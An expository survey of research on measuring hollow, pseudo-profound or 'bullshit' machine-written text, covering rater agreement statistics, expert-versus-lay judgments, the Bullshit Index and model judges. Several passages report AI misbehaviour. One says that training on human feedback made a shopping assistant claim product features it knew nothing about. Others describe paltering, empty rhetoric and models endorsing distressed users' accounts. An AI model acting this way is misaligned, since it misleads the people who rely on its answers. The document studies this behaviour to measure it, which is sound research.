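The 28 writers then served as expert judges, though never of their own excerpts, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. Each judge read one human and one machine excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. The experts agreed moderately well about writing quality (kappa = .41), while the general readers hardly agreed at all (kappa = .08).

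With ordinary prompting, the experts strongly preferred the human excerpts (odds ratio 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower values mean a preference for the human), while the general readers already favored the machine. After fine-tuning, the experts also favored the machine (1.87), and the general readers favored it much more strongly (5.42).

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report percentages, which are easier to turn into a gap. These are the shares of pairs in which a majority of judges chose the machine's excerpt:

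| Question and condition | Experts | Lay readers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted | 17.3% | 56.0% | 38.7 |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned | 62.2% | 68.9% | 6.7 |
| Closeness to the author's style, prompted | 28.0% | 47.3% | 19.3 |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned | 81.1% | 80.0% | −1.1 |

The two papers almost certainly report the same experiment, so the second is not an independent replication. Both have 28 expert writers, the same 50 authors, and 150 prompted and 90 fine-tuned pairs, and their agreement figures for the experts match. The 2026 paper also has 131 lay judges, as did an earlier version of the 2025 paper, though the later version changed the lay panel.

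With 131 lay readers, the difference between the groups after fine-tuning was small and not statistically significant, so the gap seemed to have closed, but with 516 lay readers the difference remained significant. The reversal of the experts' preference appears in every version, but it is based on the same 28 experts each time.

The expert and lay percentages are also hard to compare because they count majority votes, and each pair was judged by three experts but five lay readers. Suppose every reader has an independent 60% chance of choosing the machine's excerpt. A majority of three will choose it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68% of the time, a gap of about three points even though the readers are identical. This effect could explain a substantial part of the 6.7-point gap, but very little of the 38.7-point gap. Counting individual votes would avoid the problem.

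Even the large gap is weak evidence about pseudo-profundity. Both excerpts in a pair followed the same detailed description of what should happen, so they differed mainly in how the events were told. Experts were less likely to choose prompted excerpts that a machine-text detector rated as more machine-like. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of that relationship. The detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, for which the relationship largely disappeared.

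The experts may have disliked the clichés themselves, or the clichés may have made them suspect that a machine had written the text. The experiment hid who wrote each excerpt, but readers could still guess. Either way, fine-tuning removed most of the gap by changing the style.

Lay and expert readers' explanations also suggest different priorities. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay readers praised writing that "flows well" or was easy to follow, while experts discussed the narrator's perspective and quoted particular lines. One lay reader complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, although long sentences are a well-known feature of his style.

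Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that such differences are systematic. They combined five collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model that used 17 measurable features, such as sentence length and changes in mood, to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer. They grouped the readers by which features mattered most. One group, mainly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich sentence structure, while the other, mainly experts, gave more to themes, rhetorical variety and shifts in emotion. Both groups included literature students.

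If experts and lay readers value different things, a gap between their ratings may reflect taste, without either group having been fooled. One weakness of the evidence is that each collection used only one kind of reader. Business students preferred the machine's film synopses to those of average writers in 58% of comparisons, while literary professionals preferred machine stories to ones from *The New Yorker* in only 2%. The two cases differ in their readers, but also in the stories and the standard of the human writing.

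The corrected gap also depends on the quality of the reference texts. If they are outstanding in ways that only experts can recognize, experts will rate an ordinary model text far below them while lay readers see little difference. The gap will then be large even if the model's text is sound. This is a good reason to use competent rather than outstanding human work as the reference, and to choose work of similar standing in each field.

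### Advice that agrees with the reader

For advice, the closest study is *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), which examines how GPT-5.6 answers people in distress. It distinguishes soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's account of it. If someone writes that a colleague ignored a message out of spite, "That must have hurt" soothes, "She may not have seen it" reframes, and "That was cruel of her" endorses.

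The model answered 30 posts from Reddit in three ways: by default, as a friend and as a therapist. Two raters from a university's counseling program marked which behaviors were present in 60 of the 90 answers. Ninety-four lay adults did the same for the full set, with about three people rating each answer. Chi and colleagues then compared the lay majority with the cases on which both experts agreed. The first two columns are theirs, and the last applies the signal-detection formula for discrimination to them:

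| Behavior | Lay true positive rate | Lay true negative rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 1.31 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 1.28 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 1.33 |

The lay majority detected 18 of the 30 endorsements that both experts had confirmed. Chi and colleagues emphasize how many it missed, but the last column suggests that it distinguished presence from absence about equally well for all three behaviors and was just more reluctant to report endorsement. With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The experts had trouble with endorsement too, since they agreed on it much less (.40) than on soothing (.80), and the comparison excludes the cases they disagreed about.

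Lay readers rated the default, friend and therapist answers almost equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87 out of 4. But across the study's larger set of about 9,000 answers, the friend answers endorsed more and reframed less than the default ones, while the therapist answers endorsed less and reframed more. A general helpfulness rating can therefore miss a difference in content that trained people can find.

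Endorsement, however, is a hidden behavior and has little to do with emptiness. "That was cruel of her" makes a definite claim that may be true, and Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly. The 60% figure doesn't measure how many hollow answers lay readers would catch. To measure that, a researcher could keep the design and ask both groups whether an answer would change what the person does.

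### When the gap misleads

A corrected gap can be large without hollowness, and hollowness can leave no gap. These invented passages each have ratings relative to reference texts from the same field:

| Passage | Lay readers | Experts | Corrected gap | Hollow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph on the self that experts see through | +0.5 | −2.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| A similar paragraph that experts admire | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | Yes |
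| A proof with one definite mistake | 0.0 | −2.5 | 2.5 | No |
| Sound advice full of clichés | +0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | No |
| A correct proof that is hard to read | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | No |

The second row is the most serious case, because more data would not reveal the problem. In 1996 the journal *Social Text* accepted a deliberately nonsensical paper by the physicist Alan Sokal. If a researcher had used its editors as the experts, the paper might have shown no gap. If hollow writing is common in a field and its experts have learned to admire it, the reference texts may be hollow too. The field would then look better on this index than a field with strict experts.

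The third row shows what happens in mathematics, where most lay readers can judge only a proof's appearance. This is what a measure of apparent depth requires, but if all proofs look equally impressive to them, their two averages cancel and the corrected gap reduces to

expert(reference) − expert(model)

That is an ordinary expert grade, which is lower for honest mistakes as well as for writing that only looks rigorous, so researchers would have to remove the passages with definite mistakes before calculating the gap.

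Advice has nearly the opposite problem, because lay readers can check some of it themselves. Suppose a proof and a piece of advice both deserve three points less than their reference texts. If lay readers notice none of the shortfall in the proof and half of it in the advice, the gaps are 3 and 1.5. The smaller gap for advice is reasonable if advice that people see through isn't really pseudo-profound, but the index then depends on the audience as much as on the text. A researcher who recruited more trusting lay readers would get a different result.

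It is also unclear who the experts on advice are, whereas mathematicians rarely disagree about who is qualified to grade an answer, even when they disagree about the grade. When someone is thinking of leaving a job, a career counselor knows what usually happens to people who resign, a recruiter knows the market, and an old friend knows how the person copes with uncertainty. If counselors rate an answer one point below the reference advice and recruiters rate the two equally, the choice of panel changes the gap by one point.

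Some of these problems have partial remedies. To keep experts from marking down a machine's style, a researcher can have the same model rewrite the reference texts so that both sets have similar wording, then have someone check that the content hasn't changed. Reporting all four averages would also help, since a gap of 1.5 could come from lay enthusiasm, expert disapproval or both.

Rating a mixture of intact and emptied passages would show how well the gap distinguishes them in each field. The area under the ROC curve would be the chance that a randomly chosen emptied passage has a larger gap than a randomly chosen intact one. If it were 90% in mathematics and 60% in advice, the gap would be useful for picking out proofs for closer checking but little better than chance for advice.

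## Agreement between raters and the errors it hides

Expert ratings can stand in for delivered content only if the experts are reliable. Researchers usually check this by having several people rate the same texts and reporting how well they agree. But equally skilled raters can agree at very different rates in two fields, and raters who agree perfectly can all be wrong.

### Three coefficients

Suppose two raters label 100 texts as hollow or sound and agree on 90 of them. Some of that agreement would occur even if both chose at random, so most coefficients subtract an estimate of it. If *A* is the observed share of agreement and *E* is the share expected by chance, then

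coefficient = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

This is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for anything worse. Cohen's kappa, which comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen and not the philosopher G. A. Cohen, has this form. So does Gwet's AC1. If the raters flag shares *a* and *b* of the texts as hollow, and *m* is the average of *a* and *b*, then

kappa: *E* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

AC1: *E* = 2*m*(1 − *m*)

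Kappa's *E* is how often two raters would agree if each flagged the same number of texts but chose them at random. Gwet instead calculates *E* by assuming that raters guess on only some of the texts, and guess less often when nearly all the texts get the same label.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings)

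It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

The three coefficients are almost identical when raters flag half of the texts, but not when they flag a tenth:

| | Each rater flags 50 of 100 | Each rater flags 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 45 | 5 |
| Only one rater flags | 10 | 10 |
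| Neither rater flags | 45 | 85 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | .80 | .44 |
| Alpha | .80 | .45 |
| AC1 | .80 | .88 |

In the last column, two raters flagging at random would agree on 82% of the texts, mostly because both would leave them unflagged. Kappa is therefore (.90 − .82) / (1 − .82), or .44. AC1 is .88 because its formula gives a chance agreement of only 18%.

The low kappa reflects real disagreement over which texts to flag. When one rater flags a text in the last column, the other agrees only half the time, and this barely affects AC1. But a lower kappa doesn't mean that the raters are less skilled. Suppose two raters each label 90% of hollow passages and 90% of sound ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of passages in any field. If half of a field's passages are hollow, their kappa and AC1 are both .64. If a tenth are hollow,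 kappa falls to .39 and AC1 rises to .74, although the raters are just as accurate.

Kappas from fields with different hollow rates are therefore not comparable, and switching to AC1 only reverses the distortion. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing the counts in the first three rows, split by which rater flagged the text, so that readers can calculate any of the coefficients.

### What editors mean by "slop"

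Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, studied a label that overlaps with "hollow". They asked 19 people, mostly in language technology, writing and linguistics, to define slop, and reduced the answers to seven faults. Three professional copy-editors, each with at least 15 years of experience, then read news articles and answers to search queries. The editors first decided whether each text was slop and then highlighted its faults. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, which gave these levels of agreement:

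| Fault | What it covers | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words, little information | .17 | .55 |
| Relevance | Content that doesn't serve the task | .17 | .24 |
| Factuality | False or misleading claims | .18 | .75 |
| Bias | A missing or unsuitable point of view | .15 | .73 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulas | .13 | .15 |
| Coherence | Poor organization | .11 | .51 |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or unsuitable language | .01 | .24 |

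The kappas for the three pairs of editors on whether a text was slop overall were −.12, .01 and .11. Shaib and colleagues caution that slop's low prevalence makes these kappas look worse than they are, but the editors called 36% of the texts slop on average. AC1 was also low, at .07 to .21, which implies that each pair agreed on only about half of the texts.

Density is the fault closest to a lack of delivered content, and its AC1 of .55 is above the .5 threshold that Shaib and colleagues use for dependable labels. However, the AC1 was .94 for one pair of editors and only .23 and .30 for the others. The pair with .94 had a kappa of .37. Both figures would be consistent with the two editors both marking one of 55 texts, disagreeing about three and leaving 51 unmarked. They would then have a near-perfect AC1 despite agreeing on only one padded text.

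The faults that predicted the overall label also varied with the kind of text. In news articles they were density, relevance, coherence, tone and bias, while in answers to queries they were factuality and structure. The articles averaged 871 words and the answers 55, so the answers had little room for padding. If news had a higher slop rate than question answering, the two rates would reflect different faults.

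Shaib and colleagues gave three language models, including GPT-5, the same guide they gave the editors. The models called 3% to 8% of the texts slop, and their kappas with the editors were between −.01 and .03. These results are weak evidence about the models' ability, because the editors hardly agreed with one another either.

GPT-5 seemed to do much better when it searched the news articles for one fault at a time. Shaib and colleagues conclude that it largely agreed with the editors about which articles contain slop, but the prevalence of faults alone could explain the result. GPT-5 found at least one fault in 80% of the articles, and the editors did in 82%. The editors had marked 81% of the articles that GPT-5 marked, and GPT-5 caught 83% of the articles that the editors had marked. A program that marked 80% of the articles at random would score about 82% and 80% on these two measures.

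### Rating the parts of an argument

Philosophical questions have no answer key, but people who disagree about free will may still agree that a particular objection is a good one. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built a collection on this idea. It contains 951 critiques of short position texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, three of which help to separate hollow writing from other faults:

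- Clarity is how well a reader can pin down the meaning after some effort, so a dense but rigorous proof scores 1.
- Correctness is the share of the critique that is true.
- Dead weight is the share that contributes nothing. The rubric's example is a complaint that a position ignores "the nuanced complexities of the issue" without naming any.

One position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises. In its example, Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is mistaken because the premise only reports what she believes. Three raters gave the critique 1 for clarity, 0 for dead weight and at most 0.2 for correctness. Their overall scores were close to 0. An empty critique could have received the same overall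 scores, so only the separate scales show that this one is wrong rather than empty.

Averaging scores on the scales can still be misleading. A critique too unclear to check gets 0.5 for correctness, so an empty critique would look half right.

To test agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, and were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured each person's average distance from the group's final scores, which was .08 to .13 before the discussion and .06 to .07 after it. Three large disagreements remained, about how to interpret a text, whether an example was intuitive, and whether the position had already allowed for the objection.

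Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments instead of conclusions substantially reduces subjectivity but cannot eliminate it. The raters closely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. But they did not rate the conclusions of all the texts for comparison, so the test does not show how large the reduction is.

It is even weaker evidence of whether people agree on emptiness, because dead weight makes up only 5% of the distance measure. Two of the published disagreements are more informative. Four raters' overall scores ranged from .35 to .78 for one critique and from .13 to .70 for the other, yet all four gave both critiques 0 for dead weight and at least .86 for clarity. People can apparently agree that an argument has content while disagreeing about whether it succeeds. However, the prevalence problem applies here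 too, since raters can easily agree on a score of 0 if few critiques contain any dead weight.

### Averaging many raters

Averaging can make unreliable individual ratings useful. In *Insights Generator*, Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) had 12 experts rate 23 findings about why AI agents had failed at spreadsheet tasks, scoring them from 1 to 5 for correctness, depth, evidence and usefulness. Agreement between the experts was low (Krippendorff's alpha was .10), but the average of all 12 ratings had a reliability of .60, where 1 would mean no rater error in the averages.

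The Spearman–Brown formula explains the difference. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = .10 and *k* = 12, the formula gives 1.2 / 2.1, or .57, close to the reported figure. Reaching .80 would take 36 raters. Averaging helps because it partly cancels the raters' independent errors and keeps what they perceive correctly.

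The same ratings can look unreliable or highly reliable depending on whether a paper reports the reliability of a single rater or of the average across raters. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of sarcasm in synthetic speech in which a single listener had a reliability of .15 and the average of 66 listeners had .92. The Spearman-Brown formula also gives .92 for 66 listeners when the single-listener reliability is .15.

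Spangher and colleagues also surveyed published agreement on the criteria people use to judge jokes, stories, news, peer reviews and other writing. In the larger part of the survey, they found relevant studies for 679 criteria. Agreement was high (at least .80) for 4% of these, moderate (.40 to .79) for 43% and low for 53%. One study of short stories accounts for 131 of the 357 low results, and many studies measured agreement on a whole text rather than on the specific criterion. The survey also combines kappas, alphas and correlations from texts with different prevalences, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Agreement can also be low on questions that aren't matters of taste. In one of the studies, 109 mathematicians were split over whether one proof was valid.

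The number of raters can also change the hollow rate itself. Suppose the real content of a field's passages averages 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5, and "hollow" means a score below 50. Each rater adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 15, which makes a single rater's reliability .10. If the scores and errors follow bell curves, the results are:

| Scores used | Reliability | Passages below 50 |
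|---|---|---|
| One rater | .10 | 26% |
| Average of 12 raters | .57 | 7% |
| Real content | 1 | 2% |

Random error spreads the scores out and pushes many sound passages below the threshold. If philosophy had one rater per passage and mathematics had twelve, philosophy would look about four times as hollow even if the fields were identical. Using twelve raters in both fields would not fully solve this, because philosophers may agree less than mathematicians do. The average scores need to be similarly reliable, which may require more raters in one field.

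### Correcting a rate for known errors

When researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the rate directly. Let *p* be the true hollow rate, *q* the reported rate, and TPR and TNR the judge's true positive and true negative rates. The judge flags some hollow passages correctly and some sound ones by mistake, so

*q* = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

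*p* = (*q* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

In this example, two fields have 1,000 passages each, 10% of them truly hollow. The first judge has the same error rates as the lay readers who looked for endorsement in the emotional-support study.

| | TPR .60, TNR .86 | TPR .95, TNR .98 |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow passages flagged | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Sound passages flagged | 126 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
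| Reported rate | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| Corrected rate | 10% | 10% |

The first judge misses far more hollow passages but reports a higher rate, because two-thirds of its flags are mistakes. When hollow passages are rare, the true negative rate matters most. If the first judge's true negative rate were .82 instead of .86, the same reported rate of 18.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 1%. At .90, it would correspond to about 17%.

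The first judge's true positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from .42 to .75, which would put the corrected rate between 16% and 8%, respectively. The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by .46. With 1,000 passages, a margin of error of 2.4 points in the reported rate becomes 5.2 points in the corrected rate. For the second judge, the margin grows only from 2.0 points to 2.1.

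The formula can give a negative rate. If the first judge flagged only 12% of passages, the result would be −4%. This can happen by chance in a small sample. In a large one, it suggests that the judge makes fewer false alarms on these passages than on those used to measure its error rates. Researchers should therefore measure error rates on the same kind of text, from the same field, as the passages in the study.

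### When nobody knows the right answers

Measuring a judge's error rates requires passages whose status someone already knows. Without them, agreement alone cannot reveal the hollow rate. In the earlier example, each of two raters flagged 10 of 100 texts and they agreed on 90. At least two explanations fit those counts exactly, if the raters make their mistakes independently:

| | True hollow rate | TPR of each rater | TNR of each rater |
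|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who miss half | 20% | .50 | 1.00 |
| Raters who miss nothing | 4.7% | 1.00 | .94 |

Two raters provide three independent counts, but there are five unknowns (the hollow rate and two error rates for each rater). A third rater brings both totals to seven, and latent class analysis can then usually estimate all the unknowns if the raters' errors are independent. Two raters could also be enough if they worked in two fields with different hollow rates and were equally accurate in both. But researchers comparing fields can't assume equal accuracy, because unequal accuracy is one of the explanations they need to rule out.

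Assuming that raters err independently is also risky, because raters with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 philosophy passages are hollow, and three judges share a dislike of obscure prose. They all flag the same 10 hollow passages and the same 15 sound but difficult ones, so they miss half of the hollow passages, and 15 of their 25 flags are wrong. Yet every agreement coefficient is 1, and latent class analysis would estimate a hollow rate of 25% with no rater errors. Averaging the ratings would not remove the errors, because all three judges make the same ones.

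Training raters can make this worse. If a researcher told raters to flag any advice that lacks a number, they would agree almost perfectly, but they would pass the invented claim that 73% of people regret quitting without savings and flag "Back up your files". Spangher and colleagues note that, for the criteria hardest to convey to language models, nearly all the high agreement they found came from trained coders using fixed definitions. Such agreement shows that people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the definitions pick out the right texts.

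Discussion carries a similar risk, because raters who share a blind spot can become more confident in the same mistake by talking it over. In the test by Cooper and colleagues, four of the six raters had co-written the paper, and the scores used as the standard were averages of the group's own revised ratings.

A mixture of emptied and intact passages is a good check for shared errors. It should include sound passages in an unattractive style, to catch judges who object only to the style. But this check can reveal only the kinds of error the researcher thought to test for.

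Another check is whether a text helps the people who use it. The 12 experts in Manglik and colleagues' study gave two systems' findings nearly identical average ratings, 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. The researchers then gave each system's full report to six software engineers who were trying to improve a spreadsheet agent. The agent's success rate rose by 30.4 percentage points with one report and 16.2 with the other. The groups were small and everyone in a group used the same report, but there was a difference between the reports that did not show up in the ratings. A similar test for advice could check whether people make better decisions after reading it. It is much harder to say what the equivalent test would be for a paragraph about the self.

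## Indices and model judges for machine-written text

Comparing four fields may involve tens of thousands of passages, far more than expert panels can read, so researchers have built automatic measures. Some calculate an index from a language model's beliefs or vocabulary, and others use a second model as the judge.

### The Bullshit Index

*Machine Bullshit* puts a number on Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth by comparing what a model asserts with what it apparently believes. The calculation needs two inputs for each of a set of statements. The belief *p* is the probability the model gives to "yes" when someone asks it directly whether the statement is true. The claim *y* is 1 if the model tells a user that the statement is true, and 0 if it doesn't. The Bullshit Index is then

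BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

*r* = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average belief in the rest, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. Suppose three invented shopping assistants have the same beliefs about a television but say different things to customers:

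| Feature | Belief *p* | Honest assistant | Eager assistant | Lying assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voice control | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wall mount | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8K picture | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3D films | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Solar charging | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *r* | | 0.96 | 0.29 | −0.96 |
| BI | | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The eager assistant has the highest index because its claims depend little on its beliefs. The liar and the honest assistant have equally low scores and differ only in the sign of *r*. Frankfurt's account requires the liar's score to be low, because a liar has to keep track of the truth.

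The main experiment used a simulated shop called Marketplace, where the assistant has information about three products and the customer sees only the prices. Training on human feedback raised the index by 0.285. Before this training, when Llama-3-8b had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed 20.9% of the time that the product had the feature. After the training, it did so 84.5% of the time.

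The index is harder to interpret on BullshitEval, the paper's own benchmark. It has 2,400 scenarios, in which 100 kinds of assistant, such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser, each face six types of question in four contexts. GPT-4o scored 0.987 and GPT-4o-mini 0.952, close to the maximum. (The paper prints correlations of −0.13 and −0.48 beside these scores, but the scores correspond to −0.013 and −0.048.) This analysis covered only scenarios with a known weakness, such as a risky fund, and measured whether the assistant disclosed it. A model that was equally sure of every weakness and disclosed 90% of them would have an index near 1, because its beliefs would not vary enough to correlate with its disclosures. If a model disclosed every weakness, its index would be undefined.

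A model that sincerely offers platitudes scores low on the index. Suppose a model answers every request for advice with lines like "The right choice is the one that aligns with your values". It gives each line a probability of 0.99 and each denial, which it never asserts, a probability of 0.01. Its index is 0, the best possible score, although its advice is empty. A model that made precise claims at random would score near 1 without writing any hollow passages. The paper describes the index as best suited to simple assistant scenarios and leaves mathematics and coding to future work.

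### Empty rhetoric and its neighbors

The same study also counts four kinds of bullshit in the text itself, with the model o3-mini as judge. To validate the judge, 1,200 people rated answers from 30 scenarios, with ten people per scenario for each kind:

| Kind | Meaning | Increase, Marketplace | Increase, BullshitEval | Agreement between people (alpha) | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
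| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | .18 | 70% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead | 57.8% | 7.9% | .11 | 70% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid commitment | 26.8% | 9.9% | .03 | 83% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | .18 | 90% |

The increases are again the effects of training on human feedback. Only empty rhetoric is close to pseudo-profundity. Paltering and unverified claims can be specific, and someone can use weasel words without seeming deep. Even empty rhetoric is an imperfect match, because it is defined by whether language is persuasive rather than whether it seems profound. The paper's example describes a red car that "combines style, charm, and adventure", which most readers would recognize as a sales pitch.

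The judge matched the majority of raters on empty rhetoric in 21 of 30 scenarios, so its accuracy on similar texts could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. The majority is not a very reliable standard either. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that an average of ten raters would have a reliability of about .69 for empty rhetoric and .24 for weasel words. The judge agreed with people in all the easy cases, where at least 80% of them gave the same answer.

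In a second study of 300 people, a majority agreed with the judge in every case. They had read the judge's reasoning first, which the paper acknowledges probably influenced them. The result shows that the judge's explanations are persuasive, but a judge of hollow writing also has to give correct verdicts, whether or not anyone has read its reasoning.

### A detector trained on ChatGPT's prose

Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024), in *The BS-meter*, look for bullshit in word patterns instead. They collected 1,000 articles from *Nature* and had ChatGPT write an article for each title, following the journal's instructions to authors. ChatGPT had no access to the findings, so it made up data and filled long passages with vague scientific language.

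Two classifiers then learned to tell the real articles from the imitations, one from word frequencies and the other from how words appear in context. Both were 100% accurate. The BS-meter averages their confidence on a scale from 0 (like *Nature*) to 100 (like ChatGPT), where 50 means that a text resembles both equally. Trevisan and colleagues applied it to human writing and speech that had nothing to do with either:

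| Texts | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| British party manifestos, 1945–2005 | 45 | 49.4 |
| Transcripts of everyday British speech | 45 | 9.4 |
| Texts linked to "bullshit jobs" | 50 | 52.5 |
| Texts linked to other jobs | 50 | 28.9 |

The anthropologist David Graeber coined the term "bullshit jobs" for work that even the people doing it think is pointless. The job texts included chief executives' biographies and corporate mission statements, and the comparison texts included engineers' biographies and repair instructions. The averages for the individual job categories imply overall scores of about 46 and 26 rather than 52.5 and 28.9, but the groups differ greatly either way.

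The manifestos' average score is almost exactly at the midpoint, so they resemble *Nature* as much as ChatGPT, although Trevisan and colleagues conclude that politicians talk like ChatGPT and ordinary people like scientists. The score for everyday speech is even harder to explain as a measure of content, since casual conversation rarely conveys as much per sentence as a research article. A classifier trained on only two kinds of text places all other text on a scale between them, and its scores may reflect how polished or formulaic the language is.

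Some of the comparison texts also suggest that the meter detects genre. Three sets of practical instructions scored high: a car insurer's guide to changing oil, a building supplier's advice on building a wall, and a private clinic's first-aid advice. Trevisan and colleagues suspect that the publishers' commercial incentives explain the scores, and an AI detector gave the wall-building text an 84% chance of being machine-written. But instructions for building a wall can be sound even when written in corporate prose. Trevisan and colleagues concede that the meter reliably detects only "some patterns of language use".

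In the training texts, ChatGPT wrote every empty article and scientists wrote every substantial one, so emptiness was confounded with style. A better set would also include ChatGPT rewrites that keep the findings of the scientists' articles, and scientists' articles with the findings removed. A measure of emptiness should give high scores to both the original ChatGPT articles and the scientists' articles without findings.

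The same confusion can affect research on what happens inside a model. Thomas's *Mapping ‘Profundity’ in LLMs* examined how Llama-3 8B represents 600 profound, pseudo-profound and mundane statements. A simple classifier sorted these representations into the three types with 98% accuracy. However, the profound statements came from a quotation website, the pseudo-profound ones from a template and the mundane ones from the model Claude, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the sources. The statements varied most in how concrete their words were, and the profound and pseudo-profound ones were, on average, almost equally abstract.

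### Models that overrate empty language

A model judge can at least assess a passage's meaning, but early models were poor at recognizing nonsense. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and several smaller models the sentences and five-point scale that Pennycook and colleagues had used. The models rated the nonsense 3.70 on average, while people rated it 2.56.

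GPT-4 overrated mundane statements and motivational quotations by about as much as nonsense. In signal-detection terms, this is mostly bias rather than poor discrimination, and comparing each passage with reference texts would remove much of it. Most of the smaller models overrated nonsense more than the other statements, and reference texts would not correct that. Giving GPT-4 one or three rated examples lowered its ratings of nonsense to the human level without significantly changing the others. Asking it to reason step by step made no significant difference. These models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

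The longer answers that models write today need a different test. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon or vagueness. One answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while its vague counterpart says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". Three people chose the better answer in each of 100 pairs per feature, as did four reward models, which score answers during a language model's training, and three general models acting as judges.

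For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, which is slightly worse than chance. The general models also favored vague answers more than people did. Across all five features, disagreement averaged 39.4%. It fell only to 32.5% after Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature.

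A judge with these preferences would miss the passages that a study of pseudo-profundity is meant to find. The problem may also be worse in some fields than in others. The vagueness test used questions about language-processing research, and the jargon test used questions from ordinary chatbot use, so neither result shows how the same judges would treat vague philosophy.

### When a validated judge meets new texts

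A model judge that agrees with people on one set of texts may not agree with them on another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, from September 2026, started with 97 stories that people had already rated for qualities such as empathy and narrative complexity. It built a judge from the model settings that best matched those ratings, with a correlation of .646. The judge then compared 60 new pairs of stories, each with one story from a model that reasons before answering (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

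The judge scored the reasoning model's story higher overall in 59 of 60 pairs. On individual qualities, it favored the reasoning model in 89% of comparisons, while seven human readers gave that model 58% of their votes. Readers leaned toward GPT-5, but in the DeepSeek pairs they leaned toward DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason, while the judge chose DeepSeek-R1's story in 19 of 20.

Agreement among the readers was barely above chance (alpha = .07), so their votes are not enough to show that the judge was wrong about any particular story. But the judge's near-unanimity did not reflect any consensus among readers. It gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (a correlation of −.70), although the readers' preferences also leaned that way. All five model settings favored the reasoning models, so comparing the settings with one another would have revealed no problem. The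 original .646 was also somewhat inflated, because the study calculated it on the same stories it had used to choose the settings.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can recognize good interpretation, which is close to what a judge of philosophy has to do. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations, and three people also rated each one in a subset of 60. Claude gave 59 of those 60 full marks for coherence, usually on the grounds that they contained no contradictions, a test that a hollow paragraph can easily pass.

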